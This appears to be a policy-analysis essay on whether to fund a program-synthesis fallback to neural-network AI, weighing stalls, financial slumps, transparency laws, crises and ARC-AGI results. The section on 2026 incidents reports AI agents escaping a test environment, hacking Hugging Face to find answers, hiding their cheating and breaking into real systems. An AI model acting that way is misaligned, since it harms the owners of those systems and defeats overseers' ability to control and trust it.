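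### The time it takes to build a reserve

The formula assumes that the reserve already exists. But training people and building working systems might take years, during which the funder would pay the full cost and get little protection.

The delay matters more if the funder discounts the future, counting a dollar next year as worth less than a dollar today. Suppose the reserve costs $50 million a year indefinitely and its benefits of $80 million a year start five years after the spending does. At the 4% rate that Glennerster and colleagues use, the reserve is worth about $390 million in today's money after costs, compared with $750 million if the benefits started immediately. At a 10% rate, it makes a slight loss.

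Anyone who expects the crucial decisions about AI to come within five years would place almost no value on such a reserve. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI will match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks before 2030. They therefore concentrate on safety measures that developers could apply at any time, and leave aside foundational research that might take many years to produce results. On that view, the best reserve would build on existing groups and tools.

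The benefit may not grow in proportion to the cost either. Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, suggests that alternative technologies may be held back because they lack a critical mass of researchers who learn from one another. His example is the electric car, which in his view needed a large and talented group working on batteries. He calls the argument speculative, but if it applies to program synthesis, half the budget might save much less than half the revival time.

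### Triggers that break the tools for revival

The formula multiplies averages, which can mislead when the inputs depend on one another. The most important case is a crisis that forces people to switch off large language models. A reserve would save more time then, because people would have to rebuild a neglected field without those models. After a stall or a transparency rule, the models might help rebuild it quickly, so a reserve would save little time.

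Suppose, again as an illustration, that one trigger in ten puts the models out of use. The reserve saves six years in that case and half a year otherwise, or 1.05 years on average. The yearly benefit is then $21 million, and more than half of it comes from the rare crisis. That share would be larger if each year of delay also cost more during the crisis.

This holds only if the reserve's staff can themselves produce new programs without large models. Either way, estimating the benefit for each trigger separately and adding up the results is better than using one average for all of them.

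### Finding out whether the fallback would work

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher's result assumes that information arrives with time, whatever people decide. That assumption is reasonable for triggers, because everyone will see whether neural networks stall, including people who never paid for a reserve. But people will learn whether library learning can handle large problems only if somebody does the research.

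This can reverse the usual advice to wait. Pindyck changes his example so that the factory costs $1,200 and the owners must build it this year or never. Building it loses $100 on average. But if $50 of market research would reveal next year's price, the owners should pay for the research and build only if the price will rise. That leaves them $150 better off on average. Roberts and Weitzman developed this idea into a model in which the early stages of a project can be worth paying for even though the whole project looks like a loss.

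The same reasoning applies to the 20% chance that the fallback works. Suppose that figure reflects uncertainty about whether the approach can do the job at all, which research could settle. The reserve is worth $400 million a year if the approach can do the job and nothing if it can't. A funder who pays $50 million a year without knowing which is true gains $30 million a year on average. A funder who knew the answer would pay only if the approach could do the job, and would gain 0.2 × ($400 million − $50 million) = $70 million a year on average, before subtracting the cost of the research.

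Research is even more attractive to a pessimist. If the chance of working is 5%, an untested reserve loses an average of $30 million a year. With a perfect test, the average gain would be $17.5 million a year, so a test could be worth paying for even when an untested reserve is not. A real test would be less conclusive, since success on today's problems doesn't guarantee success on problems that arise after a trigger. Still, the calculation supports running rigorous trials of program-based methods over making a long commitment to maintain them untested.

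### Benefits that the payer doesn't receive

The $80 million estimate counts benefits to everyone, but whoever pays for the fallback may get only a fraction of them. The gap was large for vaccines. Glennerster and colleagues report that Covid-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40 a dose, while in early 2021 the capacity to make one more course a year had a social value of $5,800, by one estimate.

Acemoglu (2012), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, gives a two-period example from which the payer's share can be worked out for a technology that people don't need yet. If v is the chance that someone else improves on a scientist's work before the technology comes into use, and each improvement raises quality by a fraction λ, the scientist can expect to receive this share of the value to society:

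(1 − v) / [(1 − v) + v(1 + λ)]

The share is about 17% with an 80% chance of being overtaken and improvements of 20%. For an improvement to the technology already in use, it is about 58% with a 10% chance that people switch.

A company that received 17% of the $80 million would get about $14 million for its $50 million, so it would sensibly refuse, even though the reserve would be a good investment for society. A government counts more of the benefits, but it too may prefer to let others pay. Glennerster and colleagues find that vaccine capacity in one country helps others, which encourages free riding. They also find that a large country can gain by acting alone, as the United States would by $61 billion. Whether a large country would gain from funding an AI fallback alone depends on how much of V falls within that country.

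### Other things people could fall back on

V should measure how much better the program-based fallback is than the next best choice, and there are at least two serious alternatives. One is interpretability, research into what happens inside a neural network. Shah and colleagues want to use it to improve people's ability to oversee future systems. If it made networks transparent enough to satisfy a new rule, people could keep using them and would not need programs. Progress in interpretability therefore reduces the value of the fallback, particularly as protection against a transparency rule.

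The other alternative is a pause, in which people would stop developing neural networks for a while, or stop using the dangerous ones, and manage with ordinary software and human labor. V is then what the fallback would save for each year of the pause. If that is $1 billion instead of $5 billion, the yearly benefit drops to $16 million. Someone who thinks society could comfortably wait for safer neural networks should therefore see little value in a reserve, even if they consider a crisis quite likely.

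A funder can support competing approaches. Glennerster and colleagues recommend paying for several kinds of vaccine factory because nobody can be sure which technology will work best against the next virus. A funder might similarly split money between program synthesis and interpretability. The case for adding program synthesis then depends on the cases in which interpretability fails and programs succeed, which are less common than all the cases in which programs succeed.

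The formula also leaves out any harm the reserve does and anything it produces when no trigger occurs, such as ideas that improve neural systems. Klinger and colleagues would count combining old and new ideas as a benefit in itself. An analyst could add such benefits to B and subtract the harms without estimating the chance of a trigger.

### What each side disputes

The three positions on whether to pay for a reserve differ in which inputs they would change. The entries below are inferred from each position, because its supporters have rarely stated their views in these terms.

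| Quantity | Keep it ready | Let it lapse | Everyday use is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a trigger (p) | High enough to insure against | Low, at least for a stall | Not the main issue |
| Chance the fallback works (w) | Can be modest | Low, because networks keep raising the standard | Helped by language models that write solvers |
| Revival time saved (T) | Long, because skills decay | Short, if AI can do the rebuilding | Short, because companies already maintain the tools |
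| Value of each year (V) | Large, because society would have no alternative | Small after an early stall, when AI is still fairly harmless | Large mainly if large models are out of use |
| Yearly cost | Small compared with the possible loss | Better saved until people know what they need | Small, because only the neglected parts need support |

The case for keeping program-based AI ready depends most on T. It can hold even if program-based AI is worse than neural networks and a trigger is unlikely, but not if neglect doesn't slow revival much. It also depends on counting benefits to society as a whole, since few private funders would recover the cost.

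The case for letting the fallback lapse rests mainly on p, the yearly chance of a trigger, and w, the chance that the fallback works. Shah and colleagues' reasons for expecting the current paradigm to continue lower the chance of a stall, but have little bearing on the chance of a transparency rule or a crisis. The bitter lesson and the history of Cyc are reasons to lower w. A skeptic who sets p at 0.5% and w at 5%, and keeps the other inputs the same, gets a benefit of $5 million, a tenth of the cost.

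Those who think everyday use is enough can accept the original figures for p, w and V but would choose a lower T, because a reserve saves little time if companies already employ the people and maintain the tools. If it saves only half a year, the benefit is $10 million. Experience with vaccines also gives their view some support. Some reserve capacity failed during Covid-19, and Glennerster and colleagues recommend using such capacity to make other vaccines between pandemics to check that it works.

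The four inputs are multiplied, so a critic can undermine the case for a fallback by showing that any one of them is close to zero. A supporter's best reply may be to propose a cheaper reserve. One that cost $5 million a year and saved the same four years would break even at a trigger chance of 0.125% a year, or one in 800. Whether so small a reserve could save that much time depends on how many people it takes to maintain the skills.

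## How likely a stall, a transparency rule or a crisis is to force a change

Many events could hurt the companies that build neural networks without making anyone want a different kind of AI. A company can go bankrupt while its competitors carry on with the same method, and a law can ban a dangerous ability in every kind of system. For a funder, the chance that an event triggers a change is therefore the chance that it happens multiplied by the chance that people then turn to program-based AI.

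### Doubts about scaling, and what happened next

People who expect neural methods to stall usually cite the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 67% of the 475 participants came from academia, and over 60% of respondents thought a system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic.

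AAAI (2025) let participants choose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% answered the questions about robots and other AI with a body, and 36% answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. The 76% is therefore probably a share of those who chose the AGI topic, not of all 475 participants. The answer about symbolic systems is also weak support for a fallback, because a system that is half symbolic may not work without its neural half.

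Since then, AI has improved faster than nearly everyone expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

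The experts were furthest off about open problems in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median estimate was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It was written in Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

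Todd names four sources of recent progress: training on more data, reinforcement learning, giving models more time to reason, and building agents around them. Only the first is scaling as most people understood it a few years ago, so some of the skeptics in the AAAI survey could still argue that they were right about scaling in the narrow sense. But that argument is weak support for program-based AI, because all four improve neural networks or make better use of them.

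The third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project, describes a similar shift. One of its main conclusions is that scaling produced the chief advances of the past five years but is running into limits on data and computation, so developers are turning to reasoning (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). The expert panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Developers can evidently run short of data or computation without the whole field stalling.

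The supply of computing power is still growing, but more slowly than before. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic is progressing, with access to internal data and staff. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR used a score that combines the results of many tests and found that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded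 that changes in the growth of training computation could not explain the acceleration, but it removed the evidence for this from the public version of its report.

METR also guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. On that guess, the speed-up that comes from AI is

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, give the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They now think AI will probably be able to replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development.

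That forecast relies heavily on one report about one company, with part of the evidence withheld. The group's earlier record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. They had overestimated progress at a time when most forecasters were underestimating it.

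Other forecasters think AGI is decades away. LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters, gave a median date of 2050 in a survey from April and May 2026 (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). Its definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the cost of a person. Others doubt that self-improving AI will take off (Naam, 2026, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*). Neither view implies a stall. Neural networks could keep improving at their old rate for 20 years, in which case few people would look for another method.

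Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough starting point for the chance of a stall. If something has never happened in n trials, the rule puts the chance of it happening in the next one at 1/(n + 2). Deep learning has advanced every year for the 14 years since 2012, so the rule gives a 1/16 chance of a stall, or about 6% a year. The acceleration at Anthropic is a reason to lower that estimate for the next year or two, but the limits on data and the slower growth in computation are reasons to keep it above zero.

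A stall might be hard to recognize. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that progress is outpacing the tests that measure it and that people increasingly question how reliable those tests are. Once models score close to 100% on a test, their scores level off whether or not the models are still improving.

### A stall caused by money

Neural methods could also stall because investors stop funding them, even if more spending would have produced better models. There is more evidence for this kind of stall than for a technical one.

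AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on November 5, leaving it about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, puts the loss for the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, at about $1.8 trillion after local votes on data centers. American voters had just rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Constantin. She also quotes the AI100 panel's verdict that AI "is not yet paying its way", since its effects do not yet show up in economic statistics or company returns.

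AI companies have also promised to spend far more than they earn. *Fortune* reported in November that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments in its filing to go public, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue to cover the commitments, even if it spent nothing on anything else. But revenue had grown 12-fold in a year, and if it tripled from there, covering them would take a little over four years. OpenAI is in a riskier position because its annualized revenue hardly changed in October and November, according to *The Wall Street Journal*.

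Investors remain interested, however. Two weeks after the November 5 sell-off, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a web summary of the same index, puts American investment in AI at $286 billion in 2025. Even if spending fell by half, it would still pay for a great deal of neural network research.

A crash would slow the development of neural networks without discrediting them. Existing models would keep running, new owners would take over bankrupt companies' data centers, and researchers would look for cheaper methods. They would turn first to smaller neural networks, which the AI100 panel already expects developers to move toward, though program synthesis might also benefit. A crash might also cut off the private investment that now funds alternatives. A reserve that depended on start-ups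 could then lose its funding just as interest in cheaper methods rose.

Limits on construction would have a similar effect. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The bill would restrict the computation available for any purpose, so it would favor any method that gets useful results from less hardware. Program synthesis would benefit only if it could do this on the tasks people care about, and brute-force search can use as much hardware as is available.

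### What transparency laws demand

Several laws already entitle people to some account of how an automated system reached a decision. The main ones in Europe and the United States require documentation, testing and explanations, but none requires developers to build a system whose workings people can read.

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Developers must make these systems transparent enough that the organizations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, its known risks and how people should oversee it. The instructions must describe features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable".

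Article 86 lets a person demand an explanation when an organization bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to cover the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. A bank might explain that it relied mostly on a credit score from a model, and that the applicant's existing debts had lowered the score. The article doesn't oblige the bank to explain how the model's weights produced the score.

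The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for both articles. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal would not change what kind of system developers can use.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules. Since August 2025, developers of new ones have had to keep technical documentation that includes the model's architecture and number of parameters (weights). Legislators evidently expected these models to be neural networks.

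The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, deals more directly with how a system works. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they seriously affect someone. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in an Austrian case about a mobile phone company that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell the customer how much the outcome would have changed if their personal data had been different.

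A lender can produce that kind of explanation without understanding its neural network. Suppose the network estimates a 9% chance that an applicant with $12,000 of debt will default, and the lender's limit is 8%. The lender runs the network again with $9,000 of debt, and the estimate falls to 7.5%. The lender can then tell the applicant that they would have got the loan if they had owed $3,000 less. The judgment also implies that a readable program would not satisfy the law by itself, because the lender would still have to explain it to the customer.

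The United States has a rule that sounds stricter. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns someone down must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders cannot use complex algorithms if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender could therefore break the law by using a network it cannot explain, though it might be able to comply by using methods that estimate how much each input contributed to the network's output.

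These estimates can be wrong, and their errors might lead to a real trigger for change. Duke computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that explanations added after the fact are often unreliable. She suggested a possible rule banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

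Rudin's rule would restrict the architecture itself, but it would create little demand for program-based AI. Interpretable models include short decision trees and scoring systems that a person can add up by hand, and researchers can build both without program synthesis. The rule also would not apply to jobs that neural networks do better, and there are more of these over time. A government that banned networks even for those jobs would have to give up whatever only they can do. A broad rule therefore becomes less likely each year that networks improve, although narrow rules for fields such as credit or criminal sentencing remain quite plausible.

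### The incidents of 2026

A crisis is the trigger with the most recent evidence. Stanford HAI counted a record 362 reported AI incidents in 2025, and some incidents in 2026 were more alarming. During a safety exercise, over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors' instructions.

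Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but someone had misconfigured the tests and left them connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests.

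On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some of them think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back.

Opinion among researchers may be moving in the same direction. In the AAAI survey, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The surveys are only weak evidence of a change because they had different questions and respondents, and slowing down is milder than pausing.

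So far, none of these incidents has led a major developer to give up neural networks. Companies have responded with better containment and investigations because they regard the incidents as faults in particular models and test setups. People would have a reason to change methods only if they believed that every large network shares the fault and that nobody can fix it soon.

A program-based fallback becomes useful only when a crisis takes most large models out of use for longer than it takes to revive the fallback. The US government has already forced one abrupt withdrawal, but it was much less severe than that. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on July 1, according to an October analysis in *Lawfare*. Nobody would have had time to expand a program-based reserve in those 19 days, and there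 would have been little reason to, because customers who lost access could use an older model or a competitor's.

### Bans that would also cover the fallback

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a more drastic bill on September 3, citing the attack on Hugging Face. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator has set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

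*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, abilities that match or exceed people's across a broad range of tasks. The definition also covers any AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. It depends on what a system can do and names no architecture, so a program-based system that reached human level across many fields would be as illegal as a neural network, and its developers would face up to 20 years in prison.

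The words "easily be modified" could cause trouble for a fallback even earlier. A system like DreamCoder gains abilities by adding to its library, so a regulator would have to decide how many additions count as an easy modification. Narrow programs, such as one that processes hospital bills, would remain legal because a few changes couldn't turn them into a general intelligence.

Whether people would want even those narrow programs depends on whether the ban covers the models they use now. If today's models stayed legal, most users would keep them. An article in *Reason* argues that the definition would criminalize today's AI. If so, people would need substitutes, but the law would allow only substitutes that were weaker or more specialized than the models they had lost.

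The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that would limit how much computation anyone can use to train an AI system and restrict research that could bring superintelligence closer. The limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run would mainly affect large neural networks. Program search can stay below it. For example, trying all of the roughly 10¹⁶ programs of length 10 in a language with forty instructions would take about 10²² operations, a hundredth of the limit, if each program took a million operations to run.

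The restrictions on research would be harder for program-based AI to avoid. They are meant to stop people from getting around the limit with more efficient methods, and program synthesis would be such a method if it offered an efficient route to general AI. Under such a treaty, researchers could probably maintain a modest fallback, but they might have to stop if it began to rival the networks it was meant to replace.

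A court order could leave more room for program-based AI. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, *Claims Journal* reported. An order would stop five companies that all rely on neural networks, and at first it would not affect a small program synthesis company. But the plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge to halt a huge industry under California's laws against unfair business practices, so the suit has a low chance of succeeding in full.

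Another lawsuit could have the opposite effect. In September, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. If the subscribers win, companies will find it riskier to arrange a pause among themselves, so any pause would be more likely to come from governments.

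The case for a pause grows stronger if neural networks keep improving. Lifland and colleagues, who expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement because they think companies are not on track to make such systems safe. Evidence of fast progress therefore makes a stall less likely and a crisis more likely. A funder who accepts METR's findings should keep a reserve more for a crisis than for a stall, but may not need to change its size.

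### The best-supported trigger, and signs to watch for

A crisis followed by government restrictions is the trigger with the most evidence behind it. Models have already broken out of tests, some of their developers doubt that the next ones are safe, and lawmakers have written bills in response. A financial slump comes next, though it would probably slow the development of neural networks without causing them to be replaced. Transparency laws already exist, but neural networks can satisfy them. A technical stall has the least evidence, since progress sped up after the experts expressed their doubts.

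The table applies the formula for the value of a reserve to each trigger separately. As before, it assumes that the fallback has a 20% chance of working and is worth $5 billion a year, and that a reserve saves six years if large models are out of use and half a year otherwise. The 6% comes from the calculation above. The other probabilities are invented to show how the parts combine.

| Trigger | Chance per year | Share of cases in which people turn to programs | Years saved | Yearly benefit of a reserve |
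|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical stall | 6% | 20% | 0.5 | $6 million |
| Financial slump | 10% | 5% | 0.5 | $2.5 million |
| Rule that requires readable systems | 1% | 50% | 0.5 | $2.5 million |
| Crisis that takes large models out of use | 5% | 20% | 6 | $60 million |

The total is $71 million, more than the reserve's assumed cost of $50 million a year, and most of it comes from the crisis. That result depends on the restrictions leaving room for a fallback. If only 5% of crises led people to programs, because in the rest the restrictions also covered capable programs or left people content with ordinary software, the total would drop to $26 million. Someone deciding whether to fund a reserve should therefore focus more on how governments would restrict AI than on whether scaling is about to fail.

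The early sign of a technical stall would be a slowdown of a year or more at several companies at once while they were still adding computation. One disappointing model from one company would be weak evidence of a stall. As a rough yardstick, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on METR's score before the recent acceleration, so a rate well below that would be unusual.

In a financial slump, companies would cancel or renegotiate their computing contracts, and Epoch AI's figures for chip sales would level off. Share prices are a less reliable sign, because they can fall by a quarter and recover before anyone changes a research plan. If sales fell while models kept improving for a given amount of computation, the cause would be a shortage of money rather than a problem with the method.

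Whether transparency rules force a change depends mainly on how courts and regulators treat explanations produced after a neural network has given its answer. A ruling that such explanations don't count, because they may not reflect how the network really reached its answer, would make neural networks harder to use without any new law. So would a technical standard that specified which types of model are acceptable for a high-risk use.

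A crisis may come without warning, but governments are likely to respond with the bills and treaties they are preparing now, which people can read in advance. A bill that restricted large trained networks, or the computation that goes into them, would leave room for a program-based fallback. The most prominent American bill, however, would ban any sufficiently capable AI, including program-based AI.

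## Whether the fallback would be capable and transparent enough

A law that allows program-based AI is useful only if the programs can do the work. After some triggers, people would also need to be able to read or check the programs. The ARC-AGI puzzles are a good test of ability because researchers have worked on the same problems with and without neural networks.

### Puzzles with combined rules

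To solve an ARC-AGI puzzle, a person or program has to work out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to delete every shape except the largest and recolor that one to match the border. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can program the answers in advance.

In the first public contest on the ARC puzzles, in 2020, no deep-learning entry scored above 1%. The puzzles have since become harder for program search. Case and Danger (2026) explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that the designers of the 2025 version, ARC-AGI-2, removed the puzzles that brute force could solve and usually combined two or more rules in each new one. Puzzles that combine rules need longer programs, so a search has far more candidates to try.

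People still do well on these puzzles. Their median attempt takes 2.3 minutes, and according to the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), at least two people solved each evaluation puzzle within two tries.

### AlexNot, a solver without neural networks

Case and Danger built AlexNot to see how far AI can get with no neural networks at all. For each puzzle, it looks for programs that compress the examples well, and it scores candidates on both error and complexity. The idea behind such scores is that a good theory gives a short description of the data:

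total length = length of the program + length of the corrections it needs

Suppose one program takes 60 bits to write down and reproduces every example. Another takes 40 bits but gets some cells wrong, and listing the corrections takes 30 more. The first program scores better because its total is lower, at 60 bits rather than 70. The negative logarithm of DreamCoder's score is the same kind of sum, except that a program with a wrong output gets no credit.

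AlexNot searches by evolution, as FairlySymbolic does, so it needs to give partial credit to wrong programs that are nearly right. Its pattern-matchers guide the search with ideas nearly all people share, such as movement, counting and telling same from different. The search produces a range of plausible programs instead of just one, which helps in a contest that accepts two answers for each test grid.

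AlexNot scored 13.33% on the 120 public evaluation puzzles, the equivalent of solving 16 of them. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts the cost of that year's top entry at $0.20 per puzzle, over 5,000 times as much.

More computation might not help AlexNot much. Evolution can use it better than brute force does if small changes bring steady improvement. But when a task combines two rules, a program that implements only one of them may still produce a grid that looks quite wrong, which gives the search little guidance.

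Even so, 13.33% is a good score for this kind of AI. The solver in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, which writes its solutions in a purpose-built language, got 3.5% on the evaluation set of the older and easier ARC-AGI-1. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, by Trelis, describes how two people worked for three months on solving ARC-AGI-2 with Python programs and scored 1.67% on hidden puzzles, or two out of 120.

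### Ninety-one percent

Neural systems were not far ahead a year ago. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the contest, lists the team NVARC in first place with 24.03% and the ARChitects in second with 16.53%. For 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed it and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%.

Chen's 91.25% and AlexNot's 13.33% are not directly comparable because they come from different puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 has three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each. Anyone can download the public set, so developers can study it while designing a system, and its answers can end up in a language model's training data. ARC Prize keeps the semi-private set hidden and uses it for the live leaderboard on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, but some companies may have seen these puzzles when ARC Prize tested their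 models. No outsider has seen the private set, which decides the prizes. A public score is therefore more likely than a private one to overstate a system's ability.

| System | Puzzle set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot alone | Public | 13.33% |
| NVARC and AlexNot together | Semi-private | 31.53% |
| A network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch | Semi-private | 35.69% |
| NVARC, winner in 2025 | Private | 24.03% |
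| Chen, winner in 2026 | Private | 91.25% |

Scores can differ by several points depending on the puzzle set. NVARC reported 27.64% on hidden puzzles in 2025, compared with its official 24.03%. That difference is far too small to explain the gap between AlexNot and Chen's system. If AlexNot did as well on the private set as on the public one, Chen's system would still solve nearly seven times as many puzzles.

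Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC. AlexNot gets through all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes on the contest's hardware, which leaves nearly all of the allotted twelve hours for the neural network. The combined system scored 31.53%, and Case and Danger take this as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together than alone.

AlexNot probably helped a little, though the gain is real only if NVARC alone would have scored lower. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports an average of 28.96% over repeated runs of the released version of NVARC, with a standard deviation of 1.94 points. The combination scored 2.57 points above that average. If the scores follow a bell curve, NVARC alone would do that well in about one run in ten. The gain is almost four points when measured against the 27.64% that NVARC reported in 2025.

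It is less clear how far Chen's system relied on neural networks. Faisal credits the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation" but does not describe how the winning entries work. Test-time adaptation usually means training a network a little more on each new puzzle, as NVARC does. Nguyen and Trinh's own entries were neural too. The best of them, which used a tool that checks programs, scored 56.67% on the semi-private set. In another entry, a language model answered each puzzle and then wrote a Python program, which the system ran on the examples. If the program reproduced them all, its output served as a second answer, and these second answers were rarely wrong.

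The winners were therefore probably neural networks with some symbolic help. All the winning solutions are open source, so researchers can test this by removing the neural parts and scoring what remains. If Chen's solution kept most of its score, the case for a program-based fallback would be much stronger than it looks now.

The contest has also produced another candidate for the fallback, the small neural network. Every entry has to run offline on four modest graphics processors, so none needs a big company's data center. The network with 76 million weights is tiny by current standards, yet it did better on the live leaderboard than NVARC and AlexNot together. If a crisis put the largest models out of use but left small ones legal, people might get more from small neural networks than from programs. They would be unable to read how the system works, but that may be acceptable if the restrictions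 concern size.

The gap is even wider on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with games. Faisal reports that on ARC Prize's standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, and that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% when it could carry its reasoning over from move to move. Case and Danger have only design sketches for extending AlexNot to these games. Language models often write out a game's rules as code, so programs do contribute to the neural results, but a large network writes them. AlexNot is far ahead only on cost. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 testing the earlier GPT-6 Astra on the games, whereas AlexNot can work through 240 grid puzzles for less than a cent.

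### Language, perception and control

The grids are an easy case for programs in one respect, because each grid has at most 900 cells and each cell is exactly one of ten colors. A photograph can have a million pixels, and the pixel values for the same cup change with the lighting. A rule for finding "the largest shape" is therefore simple to write for a grid but very hard to write for a photograph.

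Program-based systems usually leave perception to another system. The program that detects sniffing mice works with distances and accelerations, which another system must first extract from video. The robot code that RHO produces calls neural networks to recognize objects. A fallback for jobs that rely on a camera or microphone would almost certainly be a run-time hybrid, unless people could replace the camera with simpler sensors.

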